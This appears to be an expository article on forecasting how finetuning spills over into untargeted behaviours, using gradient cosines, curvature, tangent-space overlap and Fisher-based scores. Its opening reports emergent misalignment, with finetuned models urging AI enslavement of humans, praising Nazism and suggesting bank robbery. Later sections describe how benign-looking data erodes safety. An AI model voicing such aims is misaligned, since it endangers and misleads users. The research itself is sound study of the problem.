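# Gradient and activation geometry as predictors of finetuning spillover

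## What it means for finetuning to change behaviours it did not target

Finetuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller dataset, usually to teach it one behaviour. It often changes the model's behaviour beyond what the new data covers, and may alter its responses to unrelated prompts. Researchers would like to predict these changes before they pay for the training or release the model. They often use geometry to do this, representing each behaviour as a vector in a space of thousands or billions of dimensions and measuring how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

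The best-known case comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security vulnerability and no comment or explanation. On new tasks, the finetuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original rarely did. They then asked the finetuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and a similar judge filtered out incoherent answers. The finetuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, for instance writing that AIs should enslave humans or praising Nazi ideology, while the original gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%. The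 researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

In controls run by Betley and colleagues, finetuning on secure code did not produce similar misalignment, and neither did finetuning a model to comply with harmful requests. Finetuning on the same insecure code also did not produce it when the user in the data had asked for vulnerabilities, for example for a class. The code alone therefore cannot explain the misalignment, and they suspect that the intent implied by the assistant's answers matters.

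In this experiment, insecure code is the *target behaviour*, the one the finetuning data is meant to change. The rise in misaligned answers is *spillover*, a measured change in a behaviour that was not the target. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a GPT-4o finetuned on wrong car-maintenance advice that listed robbing a bank first when a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly. Spillover can also be welcome. In the same report, finetuning on 120 examples of secure code brought a model misaligned by insecure code back to 0% misalignment. The target there was secure code, and the recovery was spillover. OpenAI's researchers trace the spillover partly to a direction in the model's activations that many harmful behaviours share. The accompanying paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extends the misalignment finding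 to reinforcement learning and to models without safety training.

Researchers record spillover among many behaviours in a *spillover matrix*. Each row is a behaviour trained, each column is a behaviour measured, and each cell is the change in the measured behaviour. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) built such matrices for 24 traits in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. Each cell is the model's score on trait B after finetuning on trait A, minus its score on B before finetuning. The 24 diagonal cells show whether the training worked, and the other 552 show the spillover. The two cells for a pair of traits can differ, because training on A may change B even if training on B doesn't change A.

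### Loss, gradients and activations

A language model uses many adjustable values, called parameters or weights, to turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one). The *loss* measures how badly those probabilities fit a given text. For each token in the text, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 1% gives a loss of 4.61.

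The *gradient* of the loss lists, for each trainable parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. Basic training repeatedly computes the gradient on some examples and moves all parameters a small step in the opposite direction. To get a gradient for a behaviour, researchers collect texts that show the behaviour and compute the gradient of the model's loss on them.

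If **g** is the gradient of the loss and **δ** is a small change to the parameters, the loss changes by roughly the dot product **g**·**δ**. This *first-order approximation* uses only the slope at the starting point and ignores curvature. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, 2026) describes the effect of a small change on the loss as essentially the change's projection onto the gradient.

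Most experiments on spillover use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows has 16.8 million entries, but a rank-16 LoRA update to it is the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, which together have 131,072. *LoRA* (2021) reports that the method reduces the number of trainable parameters for GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000. Results from LoRA seem to carry over to full finetuning fairly well, at least for one kind of spillover. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B to give unsafe advice on one topic and fitted lines relating unsafe answers on that topic to unsafe answers on others. The slopes under LoRA and full finetuning differed by at most 0.13.

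Gradients describe the parameters, while *activations* are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text. The relevant ones here mostly come from the residual stream, a vector of a few thousand numbers per token to which each layer adds its output. Researchers often summarise a trait by a *trait direction*, the difference between the mean activations when a model shows the trait and when it does not. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to write as an evil character and as a harmless one. They kept only the coherent answers that showed the intended character, averaged the activations at one layer over each set, and subtracted one average from the other.

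A trait direction can also be used for *steering*, which adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Steering towards "evil" makes the answers more evil, which is evidence that the direction is related to the trait. But adding a fixed direction to one layer's activations is a much cruder intervention than changing the weights, and the effects of the two can spread differently. When Mukherjee and colleagues finetuned only three consecutive layers at a time, unsafe advice generally spread less to other topics when those layers were deeper. Steering at different depths showed no such decline. Evidence about the side effects of steering is therefore only indirect evidence about finetuning.

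### Cosine similarity and its chance level

The usual measure of how nearly two arrows agree is the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors **a** and **b** it is

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a**·**b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖),

where **a**·**b** multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and ‖**a**‖ is the length of **a**. Take **a** = (3, 4) and **b** = (4, 3). The product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. With **b** = (4, −3) the product is zero and the arrows are perpendicular. With **b** = (−3, −4) the cosine is −1.

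The cosine doesn't depend on the arrows' lengths, so replacing (4, 3) with (400, 300) leaves it at 0.96. It also doesn't depend on their order, so it gives one number for a pair of behaviours, while the spillover matrix has two. When the arrows are the loss gradients of two behaviours, their cosine is called the behaviours' *gradient cosine*.

Two random vectors can easily have a cosine of 0.5 in two dimensions, but practically never do in thousands of dimensions. If one vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector after it is scaled to length 1. The squares of its *d* coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/*d* and the typical size of a coordinate is 1/√*d*. At *d* = 4,096, the standard deviation of a random cosine is therefore 1/64, or about 0.016. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*,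 make precise the folklore that random high-dimensional vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that, for models of about this width, a cosine of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero. Yet a step of length 1 along one direction moves only 0.05 along the other. This gap between statistical significance and size is wider for gradients, because their dimension is the number of trainable parameters. With ten million parameters, the standard deviation is 0.0003, so a gradient cosine of 0.01 is overwhelmingly significant even though a step along one gradient barely moves along the other.

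Larger cosines between steering vectors don't guarantee that the vectors affect behaviour, either. In one of the models that Nguyen and colleagues steered, vectors built from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another, far above chance, but steering with them had almost no overall effect on the behaviour in question.

The 1/√*d* rule also assumes arrows that may point anywhere, which real activations do not. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compared a steering direction in Qwen3-14B with several kinds of random direction:

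| Random directions drawn from | Standard deviation of the cosine |
|---|---|
| the whole activation space | 0.014 |
| the eight dimensions in which activations vary most | 0.34 |
| the same contrasting pairs of examples, with the sign of each pair flipped at random | 0.58 |

The middle figure is close to 1/√8 ≈ 0.35, so the number of dimensions the activations mainly occupy can matter more than the nominal width. A cosine of 0.3 between two trait directions would be about twenty standard deviations from the mean under the first baseline and less than one under the second. It would be unremarkable compared with directions built from the same data.

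Noise, by contrast, lowers cosines. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) checks for this by building each direction twice, from random halves of the data. Agreement between the two versions was 0.91 or higher for most directions, but only 0.45 to 0.84 for some. A direction whose two versions agree this poorly is unlikely to have a high cosine with any other direction.

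### Three ways to learn about spillover

A researcher with access to the weights can compare gradients before finetuning by running the model forwards and backwards over examples of each behaviour and taking the cosine between the resulting gradients. Comparing two average gradients takes modest compute and memory, but keeping a separate gradient for every training example takes far more. At two bytes per entry, one full gradient of a seven-billion-parameter model fills 14 gigabytes, and 6,000 of them would fill 84 terabytes. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) calls this infeasible for large models and uses a compressed form with 64 numbers per layer. LoRA also shrinks the gradient, but it makes the comparison somewhat arbitrary. Differently scaled pairs of LoRA matrices can produce the same weight change, and Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko note that lengths and angles may change with the choice of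 pair even though the model's outputs do not.

Comparing activations takes less compute than comparing gradients, since it needs only forward passes and the vectors have a few thousand entries. *Concept Influence* (2026), which deals with the related problem of finding the training examples behind a behaviour, reports that activation-based methods are orders of magnitude faster than gradient-based ones, though the gradient methods seemed more robust. Distances between two datasets, or between two trait directions, can be computed from the model's activations before finetuning, so they could help predict spillover in advance. The *finetuning shift*, the mean change in activations on fixed prompts from before to after finetuning, can be computed only once training is over, so it might save only the behavioural testing.

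The remaining option is to train the model and test it. Only this measures spillover directly, so geometric forecasts have to be checked against it, but it takes many runs and tests. Hunter and colleagues made 240 runs with their 24 traits. Of these, 144 trained weights and the rest only changed the prompt. They discarded 24 runs because the intended trait had barely moved. They gave each run 24 tests of at least 100 questions. In general, *n* behaviours need *n* training runs and *n*² tests for every model and training method. Steering avoids the training runs but still requires the tests. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) needed about 128,000 generated answers per model, each scored on 67 behaviours.

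Measuring the effect of a single training example directly is almost never practical. Isolating the effect of each of the 6,000 coding tasks would require thousands of separate retrainings. For this reason, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which scores individual examples for their part in emergent misalignment, has no ground truth for those scores.

### How researchers score a forecast

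Studies of these forecasts report success using three main measures. *Rank correlation* (Spearman's rho) compares the predicted order of the cases with the actual order. It is 1 when the orders match, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. *Variance explained* (R²) measures how closely the predicted sizes match the actual ones. It is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one no better than always guessing the average, and negative for one that is worse. *AUC* is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. It requires a definition of a positive case, such as spillover above some threshold.

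The same forecast can look excellent or useless depending on the metric. Suppose four spillovers measure 1, 2, 3 and 100, and the forecasts were 1, 2, 3 and 4. The order is right, so Spearman's rho is 1. If only the 100 counts as large, AUC is also 1. R² is 0.62 if we fit a straight line from forecasts to measurements, but −0.28 if we take the forecasts at face value. This forecast would help somebody decide which behaviour to check first, but not estimate how bad the damage will be.

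Even two R² values may not be comparable if one was calculated on the data used to fit the line and the other on held-out data. Mukherjee and colleagues predicted the rate of unsafe advice on new topics from the rate on the trained topic, which can be measured only after training. Across five models, the line predicting unsafe do-it-yourself advice from unsafe medical advice had an R² of 0.97, and their other pooled fits all reached at least 0.9. When they predicted each model's results from a line fitted to the other four, the median R² for unsafe advice fell to 0.67.

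The correlation also depends on which cells of the spillover matrix it includes. Including the diagonal gives credit for predicting that training on a trait changes that trait, so Hunter and colleagues leave it out. Measurement noise limits how high a score can be. When Ong and colleagues built their steering matrix twice, from separate halves of the prompts, the two versions had a rank correlation of only 0.73 to 0.86, depending on the model, so even a perfect forecast of the true effects would have scored below 1 against either version.

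## Why gradients should predict spillover, in theory

The argument for gradients applies the first-order approximation to two behaviours at once. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the losses on behaviours A and B, both computed at the model's current parameters. A basic training step on A subtracts η g_A from the parameters, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. A Taylor expansion of B's loss around the starting point then gives

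change in B's loss ≈ −η g_A·g_B + ½η² g_Aᵀ H_B g_A.

H_B is the Hessian of B's loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. It describes how g_B changes as the parameters move. The product g_Aᵀ H_B g_A is positive if B's loss bends upwards along the step.

Forecasts from gradients rely on the gradient term, −η g_A·g_B. A small enough step on A lowers B's loss if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative. A lower loss makes texts that show B more probable, which is bad when B is an unwanted behaviour, such as giving harmful advice.

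### When curvature outweighs the gradient

Suppose a model has two parameters, with g_A = (1, 0), g_B = (0.6, 0.8) and η = 0.1. Both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is 0.6. The gradient term is −0.1 × 0.6 = −0.06, so to first order, B's loss should fall. But if the curvature of B's loss along g_A is 20, the curvature term is ½ × 0.01 × 20 = 0.10. B's loss then rises by 0.04, even though a cosine of 0.6 would be very large for real gradients with millions of entries.

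A step of 0.03 would have lowered B's loss by 0.009, and a step of 0.06 would have left it unchanged because the two terms cancel. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, call this break-even point the relative critical learning rate, the smallest step on one loss that makes another loss rise. They find it by trying steps of different sizes and measuring the loss after each, without computing a Hessian or training the model.

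They applied the idea to the open language model OLMo-2 7B, using steps computed from mixtures of mathematics and general pretraining text. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the largest tolerable step for the loss on pretraining text was only about a tenth as large as for the losses on other tasks. The limits for the different tasks were about the same when the mixture was about 70% pretraining text. When they trained the model on a billion tokens, the best compromise between mathematics and general knowledge came at about 60%, so measurements at the starting point usefully predicted the side effects of real training. These measurements concern broad capabilities, though, not traits such as misalignment.

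Taking smaller steps doesn't remove the effect of curvature if the total distance stays the same. Suppose ten steps of 0.01 replace the single step of 0.1, and g_A stays constant. The first step lowers B's loss by 0.005. But as the parameters move, the first entry of g_B falls from 0.6, reaches zero after three steps and ends at −1.4. After all ten steps, B's loss is again 0.04 higher. A gradient cosine measured before training describes only the start of the path.

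The gradients' lengths, which the cosine ignores, can also determine whether B's loss rises or falls. If g_B is ten times longer, at (6, 8), the cosine is unchanged but the gradient term becomes −0.6. With the curvature still at 20, B's loss falls by 0.5 instead of rising by 0.04. Making g_A ten times longer instead has the same effect as raising the learning rate tenfold, multiplying the gradient term by ten and the curvature term by a hundred.

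How much the curvature term matters in practice depends on its ratio to the gradient term, which grows in proportion to the step length. For steps along a loss's own gradient, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found the first-order forecast reliable up to the largest length they tested, 0.01. Spillover is harder to forecast. If the cosine between g_A and g_B is 0.01, a step along g_A gives a gradient term one hundredth as large as a step of the same length along g_B would, but the curvature term need not shrink with it. It may shrink somewhat, since Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also found more curvature along a loss's own gradient than along random directions.

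Most large models are also trained with Adam, an optimiser that averages past gradients and rescales each parameter's step, so the update doesn't point exactly along g_A. The expansion still holds if we replace η g_A with the actual update, but the relevant cosine is then between that update and g_B.

### Why the dot product cannot predict one-way spillover

Since g_A·g_B equals g_B·g_A, a step on B with the same learning rate changes A's loss by the same −0.06, to first order. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves this for pairs of individual training examples. A small step on one example changes the log-probability of the second by as much as a step on the second, with the same learning rate, changes that of the first, up to an error that shrinks with η². The dot product alone therefore cannot predict that training on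 A will change B while training on B leaves A unchanged.

Curvature can produce such a difference because the curvature of B's loss along g_A need not be related to the curvature of A's loss along g_B. In the example, if A's loss has no curvature along g_B, a step on B lowers A's loss by 0.06, while a step on A raises B's loss by 0.04.

Spillover can also be asymmetric without curvature if training stops once the target has improved by a set amount, rather than after a set number of steps. To first order, a step on A lowers A's loss by η‖g_A‖² and B's by η g_A·g_B, so each unit of improvement on A brings g_A·g_B/‖g_A‖² units on B. With g_A = (1, 0) and g_B = (6, 8), that is 6 units. In the opposite direction it is 6/100 = 0.06. The spillover is a hundred times larger in one direction, although the cosine is 0.6 in both. A forecast that uses the gradients' lengths as well as their dot product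 could capture this difference.

Zhang and colleagues use the symmetry to explain why some finetuning data damages a model less than other data. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that handles images and text, to solve jigsaw puzzles, then tested whether it could still locate an object in a picture from a description. The original model scored 88.8 on one such test. It scored 6.1 after finetuning on puzzle answers alone, 74.2 after finetuning on answers with reasoning written by GPT-4o, and 84.6 when the reasoning came from a copy of the model that had learned the puzzles by reinforcement learning.

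The original model already gave this last kind of reasoning a fairly high probability. Zhang and colleagues argue that learning the old skills had made such texts more probable, so by symmetry, training on the texts should support the old skills. This is plausible, but it goes further than the theorem, which compares two small steps from the same parameters. Pretraining took many steps and started from different parameters, so the argument also requires the interactions between examples to have stayed roughly constant throughout.

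### From loss to behaviour

Forecasting the loss, even perfectly, is not the same as forecasting behaviour, because the loss depends on the probabilities the model assigns to fixed texts, while researchers usually measure behaviour on answers the model writes itself.

Suppose a model always picks the most probable token, and the top two candidates for the first token of its answer have probabilities of 51% and 49%. Swapping these probabilities changes the loss on each token by only 0.04, but the model now picks a different first token, which may change the rest of the answer. If the top token's probability instead falls from 99% to 60%, its loss rises by 0.50, but the model still picks it.

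Something like the first case may have contributed to the drop in score from 88.8 to 6.1. After training on bare puzzle answers, Zhang and colleagues' model often answered the picture questions with a plain list of numbers, as in the puzzles, instead of the labelled box the test expected. The lower score therefore reflects both the change of format and any decline in the model's ability to find objects, and the size of the change in loss wouldn't separate the two.

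The choice of texts also matters. A gradient computed on a set of harmful answers is informative about the probability of those answers, but a judge may score the finetuned model on its replies to new questions, which may be quite different texts.

### Tangent-space overlap

A loss gradient depends on which answers the data treats as correct, but the chain rule separates out the part that doesn't. Zhang and colleagues write the first-order effect of one example on another as a product of three factors. Two describe how each example's log-probability depends on the model's raw outputs. The third, the *tangent kernel*, contains the dot products between the gradients of those outputs. It measures how much changing the output on one input changes the output on another, regardless of which answer is correct.

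Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, use these output gradients to prove that some finetuning must change a model's outputs on inputs it wasn't finetuned on. Suppose there are *m* finetuning examples and the model has *k* outputs for each. The *mk* output gradients span the *finetuning tangent space*, which contains every direction in which a first gradient step could push the parameters, whatever the labels. For a direction **v** of length 1 in this space, the mean squared rate at which outputs on other inputs change is **v**ᵀK**v**, where K is the average of JᵀJ over those inputs and J is the matrix of output gradients for one input. The smallest value of **v**ᵀK**v** over all such **v** is γ², and γ is called the *tangent-space overlap*. If γ is well above zero, moving the parameters in any direction the examples can push them also changes outputs on other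 inputs.

The proof is short for a linear model, whose output is the dot product of its parameters and the input. Let **r** be the vector of errors that finetuning has to correct, let X be the matrix whose rows are the finetuning inputs, and let **Δ** be the total change in the parameters.

1. Correcting the errors requires X**Δ** = −**r**. If σ is the largest factor by which X can lengthen a vector, the parameters must move by at least ‖**r**‖/σ.
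2. Each gradient step adds multiples of the finetuning inputs, so **Δ** lies in the tangent space. There, a move of length ‖**Δ**‖ changes the other outputs by a mean square of at least γ²‖**Δ**‖².
3. Awasthi and colleagues define spillover as half the mean squared change in the other outputs, ½**Δ**ᵀK**Δ**. It is therefore at least ½(γ‖**r**‖/σ)².

Suppose the only finetuning input is (1, 0) and its output must rise by 1. Gradient descent changes the parameters by (1, 0). If the other inputs are (±0.6, ±0.1), with all four sign combinations equally common, their outputs change by ±0.6. The spillover is ½ × 0.36 = 0.18, which equals the lower bound.

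Adding a second finetuning input, (0, 1), whose output is already correct doesn't change how the parameters move, so the spillover stays at 0.18. But the tangent space now also contains the direction (0, 1), which barely affects the other inputs, so γ² falls from 0.36 to 0.01 and the bound falls from 0.18 to 0.005. Because the overlap is a minimum over directions, adding examples can't raise it, so the guarantee tends to weaken as the dataset grows.

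For non-linear models, Awasthi and colleagues prove a bound of the same form with a smaller constant, under several assumptions:

- The loss is the squared error, and gradient descent converges.
- There are far fewer output gradients than parameters, and none of them is redundant.
- The errors are small enough for the model to correct them with a small movement, over which its output gradients hardly change.

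Theorists often use the last condition to show that the parameters stay close to their starting point. Awasthi and colleagues add that the parameters must also move a minimum distance to correct the errors, and show that most of this movement stays in the original tangent space.

The theory fits language models only loosely, because they normally train on the negative log-probability, not the squared error, and have one output per vocabulary entry at every token. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a hundred answers of a hundred tokens give a billion output gradients, far more than the parameters in a typical LoRA. The bound is probably more useful for explaining why small edits can spread than for computing a number for a real dataset.

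It also cannot show whether the spillover is good or bad. Reversing the correction in the linear example reverses every change elsewhere but leaves the squared change the same. The gradient dot product, by contrast, can be positive or negative.

#### Tests of the bound in small models

Awasthi and colleagues experimented with a linear model, a two-layer network, and a single attention layer followed by a small network. They generated two populations of inputs, pretrained each model on both, changed the labels of a few examples from one population, and finetuned the model on those examples. They measured how much the outputs on the other population changed.

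In one set of experiments, two populations each lay near a six-dimensional subspace of an 80-dimensional space, and the number of directions they shared ranged from zero to six. After finetuning on 32 examples from one population, the mean squared change on the other rose from 0.0026 with no shared directions to 0.156 with all six shared in the linear model, and from 0.0062 to 0.149 in the attention model. The tangent-space overlap computed from the pretrained models also rose with the number of shared directions.

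They also tested the idea that finetuning mainly affects inputs close to the finetuning data. They kept both populations centred on the same point but spread the second one more and more widely. Its inputs moved further from the finetuning examples on average, yet the spillover grew. This rules out distance as a general predictor, but the idea was rather easy to refute here because the experiment did not separate the inputs' distance from their size. In a linear model, doubling an input doubles the change in its output, so larger inputs will show larger changes for the same parameter movement.

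Penalizing parameter movement did not solve the problem either. In the attention model with 100 finetuning examples, the penalty greatly reduced how far the parameters moved, but spillover remained large when the overlap was high. Findings from language models also suggest that distance alone predicts spillover poorly. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that finetuning Llama-2-7B on different datasets changed its safety without a matching difference in how far the parameters moved. According to *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation*, models whose parameters move similar distances can lose very different amounts of broad capability.

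It is less clear whether output gradients stay constant enough during real finetuning. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's tangent kernel changes in size but its directional structure stays very stable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similarly stable kernel in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, however, saw the space spanned by several tasks' loss gradients rotate within 16 to 80 training steps. These results may be compatible, because loss gradients also depend on the model's current errors, which training changes. If so, a comparison of output gradients would stay valid for longer than a gradient cosine.

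### How curvature could carry harmless training into safety

The bound above requires weak curvature, but Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, treat curvature as the cause of the damage. They want to explain why finetuning on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. If a hundred directions in a model with a billion parameters controlled safety, a random update would on average have only a ten-millionth of its squared length in those directions. Finetuning updates aren't random, but one might still expect training on an unrelated task to change the model very little along them.

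Springer and colleagues measure safety by the average log-probability of ideal answers, and assume that the starting model already gives these answers exactly the ideal probabilities (an appendix weakens this assumption). The model's safety loss is then at a minimum, where the gradient is zero, so the gradient term vanishes for every finetuning task and a gradient cosine with safety is undefined. For a small parameter change **Δ**, the damage is about ½**Δ**ᵀF**Δ**, where F is the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how strongly moving the parameters in each direction changes the probabilities of the model's answers.

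Their argument depends on three conditions. Most of the sensitivity in F must lie in a few directions, the finetuning gradient must start out almost perpendicular to them, and the curvature of the *finetuning* loss must turn later gradients towards them. In the two-parameter example, the curvature was instead in the loss of the behaviour that suffered the spillover.

For example, suppose safety depends only on the parameter *y*, with damage 500*y*², and the finetuning loss is *x* + *xy*. At the origin, the loss gradient is (1, 0), which is perpendicular to the safety direction. Training lowers *x*, and as soon as *x* is negative, the gradient (1 + *y*, *x*) has a component along *y*, so training starts to change *y* too. After training for a short time *t*, *x* is about −*t* and *y* is about *t*²/2. The damage is about 0.0125 at *t* = 0.1 and about 0.2 at *t* = 0.2, sixteen times as much.

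In general, sideways drift grows with *t*² and damage with the square of the drift, so damage grows with *t*⁴. Springer and colleagues call this a quartic law and suggest it explains why safety can seem to fail suddenly. If the finetuning gradient points partly along the safety direction from the start, damage grows with *t*², which is faster at first.

The quartic law is exact to leading order in this example because the damage is purely quadratic. For a general model, the proof leaves an error term of order *t*³. For small *t*, *t*³ is larger than *t*⁴, so the error could cancel the predicted damage. The argument shows how an initially perpendicular update can become harmful, but does not prove that it must in every model that meets the conditions.

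The evidence for a small set of safety directions is also mixed. Springer and colleagues found that a few directions dominated their estimate of F, but they estimated it from only 100 safe answers. If each answer contributed one gradient, the estimate could have at most 100 non-zero directions out of 4,096, however widely safety was spread. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko discarded one of their low-rank results for a similar reason. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, a study of finetuned language models, disputes that safety occupies a separate part of weight space at all.

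### The Overlap Score

To test the theory, Springer and colleagues compute an *Overlap Score* for each weight matrix:

Overlap Score = (P vec(ΔW))ᵀ F (P vec(ΔW)).

ΔW is the change that finetuning made to the matrix, and vec turns it into one long vector. P is a random projection that compresses this vector to 4,096 numbers, and F is the Fisher matrix in the compressed space. Apart from the compression and a factor of ½, the Overlap Score matches the formula for damage given above. It also resembles the expression **Δ**ᵀK**Δ** in the proof for linear models. The Overlap Score uses the actual weight change, whereas tangent-space overlap uses the worst case over all available directions and needs no training.

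Springer and colleagues describe the score as a way to assess a dataset before deployment without a set of test questions. It could replace some safety testing, but it requires ΔW, so somebody still has to finetune the model first.

They finetuned two small models on seven datasets, using both full finetuning and LoRA. Gemini-2.5-Flash then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

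| Finetuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions (Alpaca) | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected instructions (Alpaca Top 100) | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
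| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers (Pure Bad) | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Under full finetuning, the two bad-advice datasets had Overlap Scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, and the first three datasets in the table had much lower scores. The exception was Alpaca Top 100, a set of ordinary-looking instructions that earlier researchers had selected by gradient matching because they damage safety. Finetuning on it made both models far more harmful, but its score did not clearly stand out from those of the benign datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of the instructions may be responsible. This miss matters because a warning would be most useful for data that looks harmless but breaks safety.

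Separating benign from harmful datasets is also easier than predicting the amount of harm. The mathematics problems count as benign, yet full finetuning on them raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, close to the 3.98 for openly harmful answers. A score that puts these two datasets far apart does not match the measured harm well.

The test also doesn't show that curvature caused the damage. The Overlap Score measures where the weights ended up, and they could have got there because the finetuning gradient pointed that way from the first step. Testing whether curvature was the cause would require measuring how the curvature of the finetuning loss turns its gradient towards the safety directions, which Springer and colleagues thought would take too much compute.

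With LoRA, they found no similarly clear relation between the Overlap Score and harmfulness. They suggest that LoRA may introduce new dominant directions into the weights, making a Fisher matrix from the original model less reliable, or that curvature may matter more when the update has to be low-rank. Two of the benign datasets did not raise Llama's harmfulness under LoRA, so benign finetuning doesn't always cause damage in practice. Since most spillover experiments use LoRA, the score's apparent success under full finetuning may not carry over to them.

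## Controlled tests of how far gradient predictions hold

The expansion of the loss shows that gradient predictions hold for small enough steps, but not how small they must be in a real language model. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko measured this in nine transformers with 82 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained a rank-16 LoRA on each model for 300 steps on a mixture of five tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), answering yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), answering science questions (ARC-Easy) and choosing the right ending for a passage (HellaSwag). They then made small changes to the LoRA parameters and recorded the effects.

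They registered in advance the properties to measure and a threshold for each, used six models to decide which properties to keep, and ran the tests once on the other three. They specified some measurement details only in code, not in the registration, and one threshold turned out to be impossible to fail. But they report the failed predictions along with the successful ones.

### How far a single step stays predictable

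To test single steps, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko moved the parameters the same distance along the gradient and against it. If the loss were linear, it would rise in one direction by as much as it falls in the other. If it instead rises by 0.011 and falls by 0.009, the gradient term accounts for 0.010 of each change and the curvature term for 0.001. The ratio of the curvature term to the gradient term is then 0.1, which just fails the threshold they set.

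Judged by the median of three runs, every model still passed at a step of 0.01, the longest in the main test. The researchers then tried longer steps along each task's own gradient in three of the models. All 15 combinations of model and task passed at 0.01, but 11 had failed by 0.3.

A step of 0.01, the longest in the main test, is very short compared with an ordinary training step. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko trained their LoRAs with AdamW, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 0.0002. Adam's first step moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. For the 4.7 million LoRA parameters of GPT-Neo-1.3B, the total step length is therefore about 0.0002 × √4,700,000 ≈ 0.43, which is 43 times as long.

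The accuracy of the gradient forecast also depends on the direction of the change. For random changes with lengths of 0.5 to 3.6, the forecast still correlated at 0.70 or higher with the actual change in loss in every model, probably because the loss curves much less along random directions. An Adam update is neither random nor exactly along the gradient, so neither test shows how well the gradient predicts its effect on the loss.

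The link between loss and behaviour was uneven. A step of 0.01 down the gradient changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points, or roughly one test answer, in 13 of the 15 combinations. But in Pythia-410M, the same step raised BoolQ accuracy by 10 points, and a step of 0.1 raised it by 25.

### How quickly the gradients go out of date

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also checked how long a gradient measurement stays valid. While training each model on BoolQ alone, they repeatedly computed gradients on 32 small batches, found the ten main directions in which these gradients varied, and compared them with the ten from step 8. Even two estimates from the same step don't overlap fully, because each uses only a few batches. The researchers therefore counted the directions as having rotated only once their overlap with the step 8 directions fell clearly below the overlap between same-step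 estimates.

The directions rotated at a median of step 16 in seven models, step 32 in GPT-Neo-1.3B and step 80 in DistilGPT-2. Step 16 was the first step compared with step 8, so the directions in the seven models may have rotated sooner. Later in training, the overlap settled at 0.02 to 0.17, where 1 means the same ten-dimensional space. A gradient cosine compares average gradients rather than these ten directions, so it may stay valid for longer.

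### The failed match with steering vectors

If a gradient step moved activations along the matching steering vector, researchers could forecast finetuning from the vector, which takes less compute to obtain. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested this for film reviews. They took one gradient step on SST-2, measured the average change in activations, and compared it with a steering vector, the mean activations on positive reviews minus those on negative ones. Even at the best of three layers, the median cosines ranged from −0.22 to 0.22 across the nine models, and none reached the registered threshold of 0.30. The same researchers had found a cosine of 0.58 in an earlier experiment with another model and different prompts.

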